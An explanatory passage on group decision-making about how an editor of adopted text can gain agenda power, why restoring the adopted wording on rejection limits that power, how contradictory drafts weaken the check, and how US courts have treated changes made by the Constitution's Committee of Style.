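A second vote protects the group better, but only if rejecting the edited text restores the text the group already adopted. Suppose the five members in the playground example have settled on 50, and an editor who prefers 90 changes it to 70. If rejecting her version restores 50, the members at 20, 40 and 50 vote it down. If the deadline has passed and the only alternative is the old reversion of 30, her version passes by three to two. She then has as much power as a permanent drafter, even though the group chose its original text fairly.

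This protection works poorly when the adopted text contradicts itself. An editor of the town's budget policy has to drop one of the three clauses, and that choice decides which member wins. The threat of restoring the adopted text does little to restrain the editor, because the town can't carry out a contradictory policy. Incoherent drafting therefore gives the editor power, just as a bad reversion gives a drafter power. List and Pettit mention groups that let an authority settle such conflicts, and suggest that members could have a right to appeal.

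Voting separately on every edit could create new contradictions. It would be safer to accept the edits nobody objects to and restore the adopted wording wherever someone objects. If that wording contradicts itself, the editor can report the conflict and have the members vote on complete repaired versions, each giving up a different clause.

US courts have tried to limit an editor after the fact. Writing for SCOTUSblog, Treanor counted four decisions in 50 years in which the Supreme Court held that the Committee of Style had no right to change the Constitution's meaning and that any changes of substance should be disregarded. Schwartz objects that the delegates never clearly imposed that limit and that they approved the final words. The rule also requires judges to reconstruct an earlier text that may never have existed as a single document. A residents' association has no such court, and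 once the city has its letter, the edited version is the one that counts.
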